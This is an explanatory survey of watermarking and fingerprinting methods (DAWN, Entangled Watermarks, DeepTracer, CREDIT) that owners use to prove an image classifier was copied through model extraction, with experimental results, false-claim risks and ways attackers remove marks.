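An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove that a competitor's model is a copy. A *watermark* is an unusual response that the owner plants in the victim model or its answers, so that a clone will reproduce it. A *fingerprint* relies on quirks the victim already has, such as the exact position of its decision boundary. To test a suspect model, the owner usually sends it chosen inputs and counts how often it returns the expected labels.

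### DAWN

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes a service that deliberately returns a wrong label for a tiny share of queries. Large networks can memorise isolated exceptions, so a clone trained on the answers tends to learn the wrong labels too. These labels are meant to mark the clone, and are too rare to protect the victim by making the clone inaccurate.

For each input, the service computes a keyed hash, a number that looks random to anyone without the secret key but never changes for the same input. If the first half of the hash, read as a fraction between 0 and 1, is below a chosen share r, the service uses the second half to shuffle the highest scores and returns the new top label. A repeated query gets the same wrong label, so majority voting can't expose it.

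An attacker could send a slightly altered copy of each picture, which has a different hash, and discard pictures whose label changes. To prevent this, the service can hash a coarse summary of the victim's hidden-layer values instead of the picture. In a test on digits, 74% to 93% of altered copies of marked pictures were also marked.

The owner marks a fraction r of queries by returning a deliberately wrong label. To set r, the owner divides the number of marks needed for proof by the number of queries an attacker is likely to need for a useful copy. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, 109 marks in 100,000 queries gives 0.109%. Across six victim models, r ranged from 0.027% to 0.426%. Honest customers get wrong labels at the same rate, so at the highest rate, a customer who sends 10,000 images of digits receives about 43 deliberate errors.

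Attacks that use few queries are a problem for this calculation because they collect few marks. Shi and colleagues sent only 5,000 pictures to a CIFAR-10 classifier, so they would have collected about five marks if the owner mislabeled 0.109% of answers. The owner would have to mislabel 2.2% of all answers to plant 109 marks.

### How likely is a false claim?

Suppose an independent model matches each mark with probability 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The probability that it matches at least h of n marks is

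P = Σ C(n, k) · (1/K)^k · (1 − 1/K)^(n − k), summed from k = h to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k marks from n. With ten classes and ten marks, an independent model matches five or more with a probability of 0.0016. That sounds small, but each customer has a different set of marks. An owner with a million customers could expect about 1,600 of the sets to match an innocent model.

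With 109 marks and at least 55 matches, P is about 1.9 × 10⁻²⁶. Testing a million customers' marks raises the chance of a false match to at most 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰.

Assuming a 1/K chance of matching each mark may favor the owner too much. DAWN can shuffle only the highest scores, so the wrong label may be a plausible second choice that an independent model would also give. But even if that chance were 20% instead of 10%, the probability of a false match across a million customers would be only about one in 700,000.

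Szyller and colleagues tested DAWN against a label-only attack that mostly sends synthetic images and against Knockoff Nets, which received full probability vectors. An ownership claim succeeded if the clone reproduced more than half the marks.

| Answers | Victim | Clone accuracy without DAWN | Clone accuracy with DAWN | Marks reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | MNIST digits | 95% | 78.93% | 100% |
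| Labels | Traffic signs | 61.00% | 61.43% | 98.23% |
| Labels | CIFAR-10 | 60.03% | 60.95% | 71.17% |
| Probabilities | Traffic signs, larger network | 97.43% | 97.72% | 100% |
| Probabilities | CIFAR-10, larger network | 88.27% | 88.41% | 100% |
| Probabilities | 256 kinds of object | 72.74% | 71.98% | 93.54% |

Every clone failed the ownership test, which is the result the owner would want. Elsewhere, the paper gives 72.54% instead of 100% for the larger traffic-sign network, which is still enough. The label-only results come from an attack that reuses its stored pictures many times. DFMS-HL trains mostly on fresh pictures, so its clone might train on each wrong label only once and never memorise it. The experiments don't include such an attack.

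### Why ordinary watermarks disappear

Owners can also watermark the victim during training, often with a method borrowed from backdoor attacks. For example, the owner adds a small white square to some pictures of a 1, labels them "9", and includes them in the training set. Anyone who steals the weights also gets the backdoor, but someone who copies the victim through queries usually doesn't.

*Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) shows how an attacker can remove a watermark without looking for it. Its example is a classifier of two features, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, that answers "positive" if x₁ + x₂ > 1. As a watermark, the owner also trains it to answer "positive" whenever x₂ = −1, a value that no ordinary input has. An attacker who sends only ordinary inputs gets a clone with almost the same rule, which answers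 "positive" if roughly 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1 > 0. But the clone's hidden neurons treat negative values of x₂ as zero, so at x₂ = −1 the total is at most 0.96 − 1 = −0.04, and the clone answers "negative".

The same thing happens in larger networks. Jia and colleagues found that marked pictures activated different neurons from ordinary ones, so the victim had in effect learned two separate tasks, and queries about one revealed little about the other.

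### Entangled Watermarks

Jia and colleagues therefore train the victim to represent marked pictures and real pictures of the target class in the same way. For each picture, they divide its total closeness to the others in its own group by its total closeness to all the other pictures. The closeness of two pictures is e^(−distance²/T), where T is a temperature. The *soft nearest neighbour loss* is the average negative logarithm of this ratio. Suppose T is 1 and a marked picture has two neighbours, another marked picture at distance 1 and a real 9 at distance 2. The ratio is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If the real 9 moves to distance 1, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. Training mixes the two groups by increasing this loss while reducing the usual classification loss.

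In the tests, the attacker used the victim model to label the victim's own training pictures. The clones reproduced 65.68% of the entangled marks on digits, compared with 0.31% of ordinary backdoor marks. On clothing, the figures were 58.1% and 8.96%. On CIFAR-10, they were 18.74% and 7.83%, and both varied by more than 12 points between runs. The watermark lowered the victim's accuracy by 0.81 points on average.

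The owner needs at most about 100 queries to claim with 95% confidence that a model is a copy. This standard is much weaker than DAWN's, because the test can wrongly flag up to one in twenty independent models as copies.

### DeepTracer and label-only clones

In DeepTracer, Yang and colleagues build the marks from the victim's ordinary inputs. They shrink pictures from four classes to a quarter of their size, join them into one picture, and give it the label an unmarked model finds least likely. They choose four classes that cover different parts of the victim's feature space, so that an attacker who copies the main task has to learn roughly the same features. An extra loss pulls the outputs for marked pictures towards those for the target class.

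The owner then makes a practice clone and an unmarked model. The owner keeps only the marks that work on the victim and the practice clone but fail on the unmarked model. If the suspect returns the target label for more than 20% of these marks, the owner claims it is a copy.

The next table covers attackers who saw only labels. In each cell, the first figure is the clone's accuracy and the second is the share of marks it reproduced.

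| Victim | Attack | Ordinary backdoor | Entangled Watermarks | DeepTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Jacobian-based | 81.48% / 13.51% | 83.58% / 56.96% | 80.69% / 86.90% |
| | Knockoff Nets | 57.22% / 11.60% | 38.62% / 0% | 64.57% / 100% |
| | DFME | 57.48% / 85.18% | 54.46% / 0% | 68.21% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Jacobian-based | 52.88% / 9.25% | 51.72% / 71.18% | 57.98% / 77.10% |
| | Knockoff Nets | 74.76% / 9.00% | 58.69% / 4.67% | 67.01% / 74.70% |
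| | DFME | 46.63% / 54.84% | 18.70% / 34.72% | 16.69% / 97.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | Jacobian-based | 13.07% / 0.33% | 14.91% / 0% | 14.07% / 31.50% |
| | Knockoff Nets | 31.03% / 1.13% | 31.58% / 1.04% | 34.18% / 100% |
| | DFME | 6.82% / 21.66% | 2.28% / 0% | 5.18% / 75.60% |

DeepTracer passes its 20% threshold every time, but several of these clones are so inaccurate that proving ownership of them has little value. A poor clone may also give the target label to most inputs, marked or not, which would produce a high score even if the clone hadn't learned the watermark. This could explain an odd result for Entangled Watermarks on CIFAR-10, where the victim gave the target label to only 19.44% of the marked inputs but the Jacobian-based clone gave it to 71.18%.

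Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10 is a better test because the clone was reasonably accurate. The clone reproduced 98.75% of DeepTracer's marks when it learned from probabilities and 74.70% when it learned from labels. For MEA-Defender, another recent watermark, the share fell from 92.15% to 36.17%. Hiding the probabilities can therefore make copying harder to prove, because labels also carry less information about the watermark.

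### Fingerprints and certified verification

An owner can fingerprint a victim model by finding inputs very close to its decision boundary. Independently trained models have slightly different boundaries, so they should disagree with the victim on many of these inputs, while a copy should agree more often. Label-only clones are harder to identify this way because they reproduce the victim's correct answers better than its mistakes, and the fingerprint depends on the peculiarities they copy least well.

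Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, tested one such method, IPGuard, on clones of CIFAR-10 classifiers. They measured the probability that a random clone scores higher than a random independent model, which would be 50% if the method were only guessing. IPGuard's results ranged from 40.74% to 67.90%. They also report that IPGuard lowered one victim's accuracy from 95.70% to 91.08%. Taking a fingerprint should leave the model unchanged, so their version of IPGuard may not be a fair test of the method.

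CREDIT, their own method, compares the hidden features of the two models. It adds Gaussian noise to the victim's features and estimates the *mutual information* between the two sets, which is how much one reveals about the other. The noise sets an upper limit on this quantity for any suspect:

β = nΔ² / (2σ²)

Here n is the number of inputs, Δ is the largest possible change in the features between neighbouring inputs, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The owner claims a copy if the estimate exceeds

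τ = β · [1 − ρ · exp(−Qβ / (ηd|V|))]

where Q is the attacker's query budget, d is the number of features, |V| is the number of test inputs, and ρ and η are constants between 0 and 1. If β is 2, ρ is 0.5 and the exponent is −1, the threshold is 1.63. Shen and colleagues prove that the probabilities of a false accusation and a missed copy fall exponentially as |V| grows.

The certificate depends on strong assumptions. The owner must be able to read the suspect's hidden features, which an ordinary interface doesn't return, and must know or guess Q. The features must also stay within fixed bounds. The published bound on the probability of a false accusation is exp(−2|V|τ²/C²), where C limits how much any one input can change the estimate. This bound holds as written only if independent models share essentially no information with the victim.

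But two good classifiers for the same task do share information. If they agree on 90% of pictures from ten equally common classes and their errors are evenly spread, their labels alone share about 1.76 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Their hidden features must share at least as much, so an honest competitor could exceed a threshold of 1.63.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, CREDIT separated clones from independent models perfectly, and the victim models lost 0.2 to 1.0 points of accuracy. But the independent models had entirely different training set-ups, which makes them easier to distinguish from clones than models trained more like the victim would be. The attacks were knowledge distillation and random Knockoff Nets queries, and the results don't include a separate test of label-only clones.

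### Removing the mark

An attacker can remove most of DAWN's marks by training a second clone on new photographs labelled by the first, which requires no queries to the victim. When Szyller and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 100,000 new ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell from 88.41% for the first clone to 84.85% for the second, which reproduced only 11.88% of the marks. Further training of the first clone worked about as well. They concede that DAWN cannot protect against an attacker with unlimited natural images. With the label-only synthetic attack, a second clone lost much more accuracy, between 8 and 22 points.

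Attackers who know about Entangled Watermarks can train the clone to separate marked pictures from real ones. When they correctly guessed the watermark's two classes, the share of marks the clone reproduced on digits fell from 41.62% to 0.08%. When they guessed wrong, it fell only to 30.14%, and a ten-class victim has 90 possible pairs.

### Accusing an independent model

DAWN's probability calculation accounts for chance matches but not for an accuser who cheats. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the accuser registers as marks adversarial examples that fool many models in the same way, so an independent model can match them and appear stolen. The attack always succeeded against ownership tests that followed the general procedure studied, and it also worked against Amazon's Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports similar weaknesses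 in three fingerprinting methods and proposes targeted fingerprints as a remedy.

DAWN's procedure requires the owner to publish timestamped hashes of the model and the marks before making a claim. This stops an accuser from choosing marks after seeing a competitor's model, but adversarial examples registered as marks can work on models the accuser has never seen. Even an honest developer can rebut a successful test only by showing that they registered their own model before the accuser did.

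### Getting the suspect to answer

An owner can test a clone for a watermark only if someone makes the clone available. Szyller and colleagues exclude attackers who keep the clone private, including those who want it only for practising adversarial examples. A thief who sells access can compare each query with the pictures used for copying, which takes about 30 to 40 milliseconds, and change the answer if one matches. The owner can avoid an exact match by adding noise to the test pictures. In the experiments, more than half the watermarks still worked with moderate noise.

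DAWN also needs a judge whom both sides trust with confidential models and watermarks. Szyller and colleagues suggest running the judge's software on protected hardware, which could show that the software ran the test correctly. The owner would still have to persuade a court, or the company hosting the clone, to accept the result as proof of copying.
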